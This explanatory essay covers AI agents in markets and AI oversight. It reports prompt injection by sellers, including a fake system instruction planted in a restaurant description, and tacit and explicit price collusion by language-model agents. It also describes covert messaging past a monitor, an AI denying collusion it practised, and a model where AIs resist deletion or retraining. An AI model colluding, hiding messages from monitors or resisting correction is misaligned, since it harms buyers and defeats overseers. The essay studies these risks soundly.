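Participants in Project Deal could not approve or reject a deal before their agent made it, an arrangement that Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, compares such agents to the representatives in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, whose agreements bind the people who authorised them. Users can protect themselves by requiring an agent to ask before it spends more than a certain sum, though each request takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

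### Finding sellers and choosing among offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft to study how agents search and choose. In one version, AI agents for customers ordered Mexican food from AI agents for restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other order was worth nothing. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 at a suitable restaurant came out $22 ahead, while one who paid $15 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted lost $15.

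When each customer agent received the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible combined result for all customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Those using commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, because they could ask about amenities, which the rule ignored.

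When the list of search results grew from 3 restaurants to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better choices.

Part of the explanation may be that every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received. A quick reply gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times as much advantage as a better offer did. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with longer lists contacted more unsuitable restaurants, which made a bad proposal more likely to arrive first.

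These models are well behind those of late 2026, so the numbers are probably out of date. But any similar bias would bring back the problem for the market. If the first reply wins, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices. Stock exchanges have had a similar race for speed. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews one response, the batch auction, which collects orders for a short interval and processes them together. A marketplace for agents could likewise hold all proposals for ten seconds and then deliver them in random order.

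Sellers can also lie. Bansal and colleagues had some restaurants advertise fake awards and invented reviews, or warn of food poisoning at nearby competitors. Others used *prompt injection*, hiding commands to the AI in text that it reads as part of its task. One restaurant's description included a fake system instruction that customer agents must always choose that restaurant. The researchers found weaknesses across models.

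Fake reviews fool people too, but a diner would probably ignore a menu that said he had to eat there. A language model may confuse the seller's text with its user's instructions, because it receives both in much the same form. Selling agents have also been manipulated. When an early version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

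Even honest sellers may have to adapt to how the agents choose. Baronchelli describes a study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between comparable products and papers. The models preferred descriptions written by other language models more strongly than human judges did. A shopkeeper who writes well might therefore need an AI to rewrite the shop's offers, even if customers gain nothing.

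### Stronger and weaker agents

Project Deal is the best evidence so far on what happens when some people have better agents than others. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office told Claude what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language in a Slack channel. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

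Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, without telling participants which of the four would count. In two, all agents used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, each roughly an eighth of the average price of $20.05. Rowan's agent bought a bike for $65 when Opus was selling it, but for only $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have done better partly by finding better opportunities rather than by haggling better. Their users benefited either way.

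Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Items from sellers who asked for aggressive tactics sold for about $6 more, almost entirely because those sellers had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics did not pay less. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Someone with a weak agent probably can't compensate with better instructions.

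People did not notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Baronchelli attributes this to people seeing the deal they got but not the one they might have got. That will usually be true in real markets, but it cannot fully explain this result, because the survey showed participants the outcomes of all four versions. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants may have cared less about a few dollars than about whether they liked what they got.

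The same percentage of someone's rent or salary would matter much more. An agent could report the best offers it turned down, so its user could compare them with the deal. But if the agent is weak, the offers it turned down are likely to be poor too. A user would learn more by occasionally asking a different agent for a quote on the same thing.

### Bargaining over noise and pollution

So far the agents have bought things that somebody wanted to sell. But many conflicts concern an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal, such as noise or pollution. Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, the people affected could settle these conflicts themselves. In a textbook example from CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, fishermen pay the owners of banana plantations to produce less.

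People harmed by something like traffic pollution could bargain with those who cause it, but this is usually too much trouble to arrange, so governments make general rules instead. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make such bargaining nearly free. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that charges diesel trucks a "clean air fee" for using the street. A truck's agent pays the fee or finds another route, whichever is cheaper. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop their charges to clear the way.

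Suppose a pastry shop's mixer wakes a neighbour at four every morning. Starting at four instead of six is worth $30 a day to the shop, and the neighbour would put up with the noise for $20 a day. If she has a right to quiet, the shop can pay her $25 a day and start at four, which leaves both better off. If the shop has a right to make noise, she would have to pay it at least $30 a day to wait until six, but quiet is worth only $20 to her, so she doesn't. The mixer starts at four in both cases, and the legal right determines only whether the shop pays her.

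If the noise cost her $40 a day, the mixer would start at six in both cases. Agents might also find a better solution that a simple ban on early starts would miss, such as a rubber mat that stops the noise for $5 a day.

The example assumes that both sides' valuations are known. In practice, the neighbour's agent might demand $35 in the hope of a larger payment, while the shop's agent insists that an early start is worth only $15. If neither backs down, both sides miss out on a gain of $10 a day. The traders in the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues missed out on gains in much the same way.

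Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's valuation is private and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy. Suppose the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Even the best procedure completes a deal only when the gain is at least $25. It misses 44% of worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total possible gain, because the missed deals have small gains.

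The theorem still applies to more capable agents. After surveying trading systems from floor trading to AI agents, Aldridge concludes that such impossibility results persist and only their cost changes. Krier suggests cryptographic methods that would let agents communicate preferences without revealing sensitive data. These methods can keep a number secret, but they can't show that someone honestly stated how much noise bothers them. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers show in *Coasean Keep-away* that bargaining can remain costly even when there are few parties and they can communicate freely.

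Bargaining that takes little effort can even make people's wishes harder to judge. A commenter on Krier's essay pointed out that some friction is useful, because the effort of overcoming it shows that someone cares. AI already makes it trivial to send customised job applications, so employers can infer less from each one about the applicant's interest.

When a deal needs everyone's agreement, any one person can hold it up. Suppose a building is worth $1 million to a developer, and each of 100 homeowners would accept $8,000 to allow it. The total is $800,000, so the project is worthwhile. But if every homeowner must agree, each can hold out for more, and if they all demand $12,000, the total rises to $1.2 million and the deal fails.

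Krier's remedy is a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because everyone receives the same price, exaggerating gains a member nothing and may prevent a deal. But if the members' figures determine the price, whoever enters the highest figure can raise it by exaggerating.

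The club could remove that incentive by having the developer fix a price in advance, say $10,000 per home, but some worthwhile deals would then fail. Suppose 99 homeowners would accept $8,000 and the last one truly needs $50,000. The total is $842,000, still less than the building is worth, but the last homeowner refuses $10,000 and the project fails.

Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of the price they claim, and making any group that blocks a project compensate those who lose by it. At 2% a year, someone who claimed $50,000 would pay $1,000 annually. The charge discourages bluffing, but it also falls on people who really are that attached to their neighbourhood. Somebody would have to impose it, because the homeowners most likely to hold out have the least reason to join a voluntary scheme.

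Unequal wealth affects even the two-party case. Suppose the neighbour is poor and can afford only $5 a day for quiet, but would want $40 to give it up. If the shop has the right to make noise, her $5 is too little to get it to wait. If she has the right to quiet, the shop's $30 is too little to get her to give it up. They make no deal in either case, so whether she sleeps depends only on who has the legal right.

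Krier accepts this. He writes that the starting rights are a collective choice that agents cannot make for people. He would begin with existing law and change it democratically. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he wants agents to vote with equal weight instead of paying.

Krier is less worried about unequal agents, because he expects them to become cheap and notes that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's. A reader on the Cosmos Institute's blog, where the essay appeared, objected that a world of contracts for everything might still favour people with better agents. The comparison with phones is weak because an agent's advantage in bargaining depends on how it compares with the other side's agent, while a better phone gives a caller no advantage over the person on the other end. Krier suggests vouchers to give everyone access to an agent, but a basic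 agent could still lose to a better one.

### An auction with equal budgets

Unequal wealth would matter less if people started with equal budgets. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction. Each receives the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction continues until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. This condition, called the *envy test*, allows people to end up with different things.

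In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each person's AI agent the same budget in a special currency to bid for shared resources. In one example, two agents seek the same holiday accommodation for their users. An agent that gives way can keep or earn currency for requests that matter more to its user.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and two rooms are available. Ana's agent buys the beach room for 50 credits, and Ben's buys the city room for 10.

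| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the beach room | 80 | 60 |
| Value of the city room | 20 | 40 |
| Credits left after the auction | 50 | 90 |
| Value of own room and credits | 130 | 130 |
| Value of the other person's room and credits | 110 | 110 |

Both prefer their own bundle, so the result passes the envy test. Ben would have preferred the beach room, but not at that price. The budgets stay equal only if people can't buy extra credits with ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want rules for any exchange between the two currencies. Such rules would also help keep shocks in a sandbox economy from spreading.

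They themselves worry that equal budgets do not make the agents equal. They cite evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals, and expect this advantage to matter more than similar differences between people because agents can interact much more often. If Ben's agent bids carelessly and pays 35 for the city room, he has 65 credits left and a bundle worth 105. He still values Ana's bundle at 110, so the result fails the test even though both started with 100 credits. A gap like Project Deal's $2.45 per purchase would come to $490 over 200 purchases. People would then have a reason to keep buying more computing power for their agents.

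Auction rules can make an agent's skill matter less. When a single item is for sale, an agent gains nothing from clever bidding under the processor auction's second-price rule. The organiser could also give everyone the same agent.

Neither measure helps an agent that is wrong about its user. If Ben's agent wrongly believes he prefers the city, the auction may pass the envy test according to the values the agents report, even though Ben would gladly swap with Ana. People who have unusual tastes or find it hard to explain what they want would probably do worst, even with the same budget and model as everyone else.

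## Competition as a safety check, and the risk of collusion

Some researchers want competing AI systems to do work, review it and criticise it, so that people never have to fully trust any one of them. A homeowner who knows nothing about roofs can do something similar by asking one builder for a plan and paying a rival to look for faults in it. Neither builder has to be trustworthy, as long as the second gains by exposing the first. But the builders could also agree to overlook each other's faults and share the money. Sellers in a cartel collude in a similar way, and economists have long studied when such agreements last.

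### Checks that do not require trust

Drexler points out that engineers already rely on competition. They compare several proposals for a complex system, send the best one out for independent review, and have a "red team" attack it while a "blue team" defends it. These steps require people who are independent of one another. In CAIS, separate AI services could fill these roles, and Drexler expects the method to keep working however capable the services become.

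People would like superintelligent systems to help them make AI safe, but they can't be sure that the answers would be honest. Drexler's solution is to ask many systems, with some competing to propose answers and others looking for flaws. Because a single critic can expose a deceptive answer, the arrangement as a whole can be trustworthy even if none of the systems is.

In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler extends this to large projects. AI systems compete to propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other competing systems. Specialised agents then carry out the work in small steps, while other systems monitor it and report to people. He recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish the basic idea.

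The essay also updates his list of conditions that help or hinder collusion.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems take part | Many systems take part |
| It can succeed without everyone | One defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
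| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision, mostly unseen |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack much of this knowledge |

Designers can choose the conditions on the right, and Drexler notes that they often have other reasons to do so. For example, giving each new problem to a copy of a system with no memory of earlier jobs makes the results more consistent. It also prevents the system from building a relationship with its reviewers.

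Whether one defector can ruin a deception depends partly on how the critics' opinions are combined. Suppose five critics review a dishonest plan, and each has an independent 50% chance of joining the deception. The deception succeeds half the time if the majority decides, but only about 3% of the time if a single objection can stop the plan.

The stricter rule will block some sound plans, because honest critics make mistakes. If five critics each wrongly object to 5% of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, together they will block about 23% of them. Somebody therefore has to decide which objections are justified. This is easy when a critic can point to a test that a program fails, but much harder when the dispute is about a policy's effects in ten years' time.

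### Collusion, conflict and miscoordination

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to cooperate, like the teams that did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in Minecraft. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the buyers and sellers who held out for too good a price and lost profitable trades. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

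Measures that help AI agents cooperate can also help them collude. Letting agents talk freely would probably help a Minecraft team, but it would also help sellers fix prices. Hammond and colleagues warn that many methods for making AI safe, including using some AI systems to oversee others, rely on the systems not cooperating with each other.

Economists call collusion *explicit* if the parties communicate and *tacit* if they don't. In tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same, or to retaliate if it doesn't. But a high price alone doesn't prove collusion. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook was listed at about $24 million. Neither seller was likely to make a sale at that price, so this looks more like a runaway feedback loop than a cartel.

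### When a cartel holds

Suppose n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price, they make a total profit of M each round and each gets M/n. Any one of them can cut its price slightly and take all of M. But the others then punish it by selling at cost forever, so nobody makes a profit again.

Let δ be the weight that each seller puts on the next round's profit, compared with the same profit now. Keeping the price high is worth

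M/n + δM/n + δ²M/n + … = (M/n)/(1 − δ).

This is at least as much as M, the reward for cheating, when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers can therefore collude if δ is at least 0.5, while ten sellers need a δ of at least 0.9. A larger cartel is harder to sustain because each member's share is smaller, so cheating is more tempting.

Fast repetition can cancel out this protection. Suppose sellers value a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents. If they set prices once a year, δ is 0.9 and at most ten of them can collude. If they set prices every day, δ rises to about 0.9997 and more than 3,000 of them can collude.

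Hidden actions make collusion harder. If the other sellers take k rounds to notice that one has cheated, the cheater keeps the whole profit for those rounds, and the condition for sustaining collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. With two sellers and a delay of four rounds, δ has to be at least 0.84 instead of 0.5.

The condition shows only that a cartel could last once it existed. Sellers who can't talk still have to settle on a price, and many prices would satisfy the condition. Shared training may help them do this, because two copies of one model looking at the same market are likely to guess the same price.

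*Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) argues that if sellers handed pricing over to AI agents, markets would move from competition to collusion. It reasons that human cartels are fragile because people forget, lose their tempers and forgive, while AI agents could examine every past price in milliseconds and punish cheats without relenting. The argument is theoretical, and experiments support only part of it.

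The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose a reviewer gains 10 each time it overlooks a colleague's mistake, because the colleague returns the favour. If δ is 0.9, continuing this arrangement is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so a reward for exposing the mistake must exceed 100. If the reviewer will never deal with the colleague again, any reward above 10 is enough. This is the economic case for having systems without memories make single decisions, as Drexler suggests.

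A reward for reporting collusion works only if it serves the system's goals, though. If training has given several systems a shared goal that people would reject, staying silent may serve that goal better than any reward on offer. Rewards also encourage false accusations unless someone can check whether the accusations are true.

### What happened when algorithms set prices

The first influential experiment used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is likely to earn in the long run. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three other economists had such programs set prices in a simulated market, with no way to communicate. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, the price at which no seller could earn more in that round by changing its own. They also punished price cuts, easing the punishment over several rounds. But the training was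 long and costly, and later studies found that the result depended on details such as how the programs explored new prices.

Language models don't need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of them in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. After every round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude.

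In tests from February 2026, agents using GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average over the last 50 rounds, 22% above the competitive price. The median was 1.72. In earlier tests with GPT-4, small changes to the instructions affected prices. Agents told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales charged about 1.69. Agents told more than once that profit was important charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would.

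The notes that agents wrote to themselves between rounds helped Fish and colleagues find out why prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then restarted simulations from earlier points, with an agent's notes replaced by a warning about price wars. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had with its own notes, so the notes affected prices and were not just justifications for them.

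These agents retaliated against price cuts, but their retaliation faded, as it had with Q-learning. Real AI sellers so far seem to punish price cuts less persistently than the sellers in the theory, but prices can stay high anyway.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such collusion survives when sellers differ. The agents used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with public weights, and could influence one another only through the market. "Patient" agents were instructed to maximise long-term profit.

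| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that kept learning | 8% |
| One patient agent and a Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
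| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Having more sellers did eventually help buyers, although three sellers raised prices further above the competitive level than two did. This may be partly because a third seller usually lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room to raise prices. By the formula, five sellers need a δ of only 0.8 to sustain a cartel, so very patient agents could in principle have done so, but they seem to have found it harder to reach an understanding than to keep to one.

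Patience mattered too, as the theory predicts. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price. Fish and colleagues found that patience had no effect when they told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, but that instruction may have been too vague. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents definite periods over which to maximise profit.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller, as in the formula. The researchers first paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways. After 10 million rounds, 25 pairs had settled near the competitive price. The worst exception was a pair of identical programs, whose prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

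Language models settled less reliably. Agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high, in some set-ups close to the monopoly price. Agents that read a summary and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they competed with each other. None of them needed to exchange messages. Bichler and colleagues conclude that a competition authority can't judge a pricing agent by its model and instructions alone, because the outcome also depends on what information the agent gets, how often it acts and which agents it competes with.

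When agents can talk, collusion may become explicit. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents on its own initiative. It later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Agents can also collude without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several goods to sell, and divided the markets among themselves.

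The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with more than one station. Pump prices rose much less, since the margin is only part of the price. Keppo and colleagues add that margins increased only where all the local competitors had adopted algorithms. This makes collusion a more likely explanation than better demand forecasting, which should also have helped a station that adopted alone. These algorithms were much simpler than language models.

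Most of these markets fit the left-hand column of Drexler's table, with a few sellers, often identical, that competed repeatedly and could see each other's prices. They therefore don't refute his claim that designers can prevent collusion, and prices did fall when Keppo and colleagues added sellers or gave them different information. But ordinary commerce also tends to produce the left-hand conditions, because sellers post their prices in public and can all buy the same few models. Somebody has to choose the right-hand conditions deliberately and keep devoting resources to maintaining them.

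The experiments also tested sellers rather than reviewers, so they are an imperfect guide to how often reviewers would collude. A seller in a cartel makes more money, but a reviewer that approves bad work gains only if someone rewards approval or if it shares a goal with the system it reviews.

### When the reviewers are copies

Many AI services run on a small number of foundation models, so a company that hires three AI reviewers may get three copies of one model. The copies can then miss the same flaws without colluding. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the three together miss 0.8%. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all the copies share, the three together miss about 10%, and adding more copies barely lowers that figure.

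A worse reviewer with different blind spots may then be more useful than another copy. In this example, two copies together miss about 11% of flaws, but one copy and an independent reviewer together miss only 8%, even though the independent reviewer misses 40% by itself.

Copies may also find it easier to collude. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People who play only once therefore have a reason to betray. A copy playing against another copy might instead cooperate, because it expects the other to make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues discuss this reasoning as a way for AI agents to avoid conflict. But if a reviewer and the system it reviews cooperated in this way, they would be colluding. They would not need to exchange messages or meet repeatedly, so they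 could collude even if both were fresh copies without memories.

Drexler considers an extreme case of collusion, in which superintelligent systems that are almost isolated infer that others like them exist and all decide to cooperate against people. He replies that systems this capable would also infer the existence of systems unlike themselves, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would recognise that a deception was likely to fail. This is a good reply if the judges really are different, but much weaker if they are the same model with different instructions, because a copy can predict what its judge will do.

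Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage for groups of agents, since copies of one base model are less likely to have conflicting aims. But they also propose several layers of safeguards, which they say will be robust only if the layers mostly fail for different reasons.

The pricing experiments suggest which differences between systems make collusion harder. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely reduced prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program did reduce them, apparently because the program couldn't interpret the language model's signals. If this carries over to reviewing, a large and a small model from the same company would make a poor pair of independent checks. Models from different companies might be better, though they also learn from much of the same public text.

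Limiting communication between AI systems helps prevent collusion only if the systems can't evade the limits. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable monitor noticing, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Both models are old, but the result suggests that more capable models may be harder to stop from communicating secretly.

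The remaining defence is to detect collusion after it starts. Investigators have to look at results, because asking the agents is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiments. To detect collusion on prices, an investigator has to estimate what prices would have been under competition, which requires knowledge of costs and demand.

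*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examines methods that people already use against collusion. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), these include penalties, audits, and leniency for cartel members who report the cartel. Leniency is the human equivalent of rewarding AI agents for exposing one another. It is harder to apply to AI agents, because an investigator may not know which agent was responsible, and an agent can change its identity more easily than a company can. Investigators must also distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, such as two reviewers sharing test results.

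Reviewers are easier to test than sellers in one respect, because a client can plant known faults in some of the work and count how many the reviewers report. Reviewers who can't tell planted faults from real ones risk being caught whenever they leave a fault unreported. The method can measure shared blind spots as well as collusion, but only for the kinds of fault that people know how to plant. A superintelligent system might make mistakes, or hide things, that no client would think to plant.

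## Law, property and market rules as a way to govern AI systems

Some economists and lawyers think that enforceable rules could protect people from AI systems, even if nobody manages to give those systems the right values. Such rules already help protect people from each other. Most people live safely beside neighbours whose values they know little about. A customer can hand a bank card to a shopkeeper who dislikes them, because the shopkeeper would do worse by stealing from the account than by selling bread.

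### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that living under the same laws as future robots matters more than sharing their values. He compared choosing robots to choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for a place where their skills are in demand, goods are cheap and theft is under control, and pays little attention to how the locals answer surveys about values. If robots get what they want mainly through trades that both sides accept, people need not care much what the robots want.

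Hanson expected robots to eventually become vastly more capable than people. People would then be like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to sell but savings to protect. He thought robots would need law to keep the peace among themselves. People covered by the same law could live comfortably on what they owned in a much richer economy.

Law between humans rests on some shared values, which the comparison with emigrants leaves out. Most people wouldn't kill a stranger even if they could get away with it, so the police have to deal with only the few who would. Law would need far more enforcement if it had to restrain everyone by threats alone.

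Laws and contracts also have gaps. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee every case, can't afford to write a term for each one, or couldn't prove to a court what happened. Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that an AI system's rewards are incomplete for similar reasons, and that human contracts work anyway because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield and Koh built on this work when they compared an AI system's reward to a contract.

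Suppose an office hires a cleaner to clear the desks by six. The contract doesn't forbid throwing away the papers on them, but the cleaner knows not to, and a court would side with the office if the cleaner threw them away. An AI system trained only on a reward for clear desks has no such norm or court to keep it from discarding the papers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted AI systems that could work out which unwritten terms a community would read into an instruction.

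Language models are already fairly good at recognising unwritten rules, but knowing a rule doesn't give a system a reason to follow it. If a system can predict how a judge would rule, it can also predict which breaches the judge would never notice.

Economists' other remedy for gaps in contracts is ownership. A van's owner decides how to use it in any situation the rental contract doesn't cover. Likewise, an AI system that owned computing power could decide how to use it in situations nobody foresaw, so giving AI systems property rights is a much bigger step than it may sound.

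### A game of attack and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AI systems the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Their aim is to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

Under current law, an AI system is the property of its owner and has no rights or duties. Suppose its goals overlap 40% with the owner's, and a replacement's would overlap 80%. The owner has good reason to delete or retrain the first system, and the courts and police would back that decision. A system that can plan therefore has reason to resist, and perhaps to strike first.

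Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. In the table, the AIs' payoff comes first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side attacks and gets 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

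A right not to be deleted helps only if the payoffs are within certain limits. Suppose humans can still make AIs work for them but have to treat them somewhat better. In one version of the game, AIs that obey get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AIs keep the peace because they would get only 1,000 from a fight. This arrangement works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and humans keep more than 3,000. If the total were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions. The AIs would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, because humans would gain by breaking it.

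Trade is different because both sides gain from it. A court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. It couldn't enforce a contract not to attack, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. In the model, each small trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack ends the game, while trades can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

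That figure treats a distant gain as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains generally just means more trades are needed, but it can also mean that no number of trades is enough. Let δ be the weight each side puts on the next trade's gain, as in the cartel example. An endless series of trades is then worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994.

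If both sides value a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now, trading every day is worth about 10,400 to each side, which is more than attacking would bring. Trading once a week is worth only about 1,500, which is less than attacking would bring. The model's numbers are only illustrative, but in general trade keeps the peace only if it is large or frequent enough compared with what an attacker could seize.

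The trading also can't have a known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack before it, and therefore before the previous trade, and so on. Even with endless trade, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing the AIs that humans intend to trade.

There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is good evidence about cause and effect, although it measured votes instead of violence. Neither study involved a group that could soon do everything the other did.

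The most doubtful part of the argument is the model's starting assumption that conflict is nearly certain if AI systems have no rights. Under that assumption, granting rights can hardly make conflict more likely. But if many AI systems would have stayed harmless without rights, letting them accumulate money and computing power could make some of them dangerous. Salib and Goldstein accept one version of this worry, in which an AI trades peacefully until it is strong enough to win easily.

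For that reason, they would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. They would also attach duties to the rights they did grant, such as reporting how a system uses its computing power. A system with property has something to lose, so a court could fine it for small offences as well as threaten it over large ones.

The model also treats humanity as one player, which leaves out a conflict among people. If an AI can keep what it earns, the company that built it loses part of what it paid for, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. Salib and Goldstein don't expect companies to grant such rights unless the law requires it. Under such a law, companies might build fewer systems that qualify, or make their systems look less capable than they are.

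### When nobody can enforce the law

A strong burglar has reason to respect a weak householder's property because the police are stronger than the burglar. If AI systems ran the police and the courts, a person's right to a house would last only as long as those systems chose to uphold it. This is a serious problem for Hanson's argument, which assumes that robots are far more capable than the people whose savings they are supposed to respect.

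Another of Salib and Goldstein's examples helps show how protection shrinks as power shifts. Two sides are competing for resources, and a war would destroy 20% of them. If each side has an even chance of winning everything that is left, each can expect 40% from a war. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

If the AIs' chance of winning rises to 90%, they can expect 72% from a war, and humans can expect 8%. Peace is still possible, but only if humans accept a share between 8% and 28%. A law that guaranteed humans half would give the AIs a reason to fight. If the AIs were certain to win and could do so without destroying anything, they would gain nothing by offering humans a share.

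Hanson's argument suggests that AIs would need secure property among themselves and would put it at risk by robbing people. But societies have often protected property in general while denying that protection to one group. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of wealthy merchants accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, which was costly for the country, but the seizures continued. AI systems could easily protect each other's property while denying the same protection to people.

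Foreign companies are a more encouraging example. They can't vote, yet few governments tax away everything they own, because that would end a profitable trade. But this protects a group only while it has something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have a comparative advantage in some work for a long time, though, as we have seen, cheap copying of AI systems can remove the usual benefit of that advantage. They accept that rights won't keep people safe if AI systems stop gaining from trade with people.

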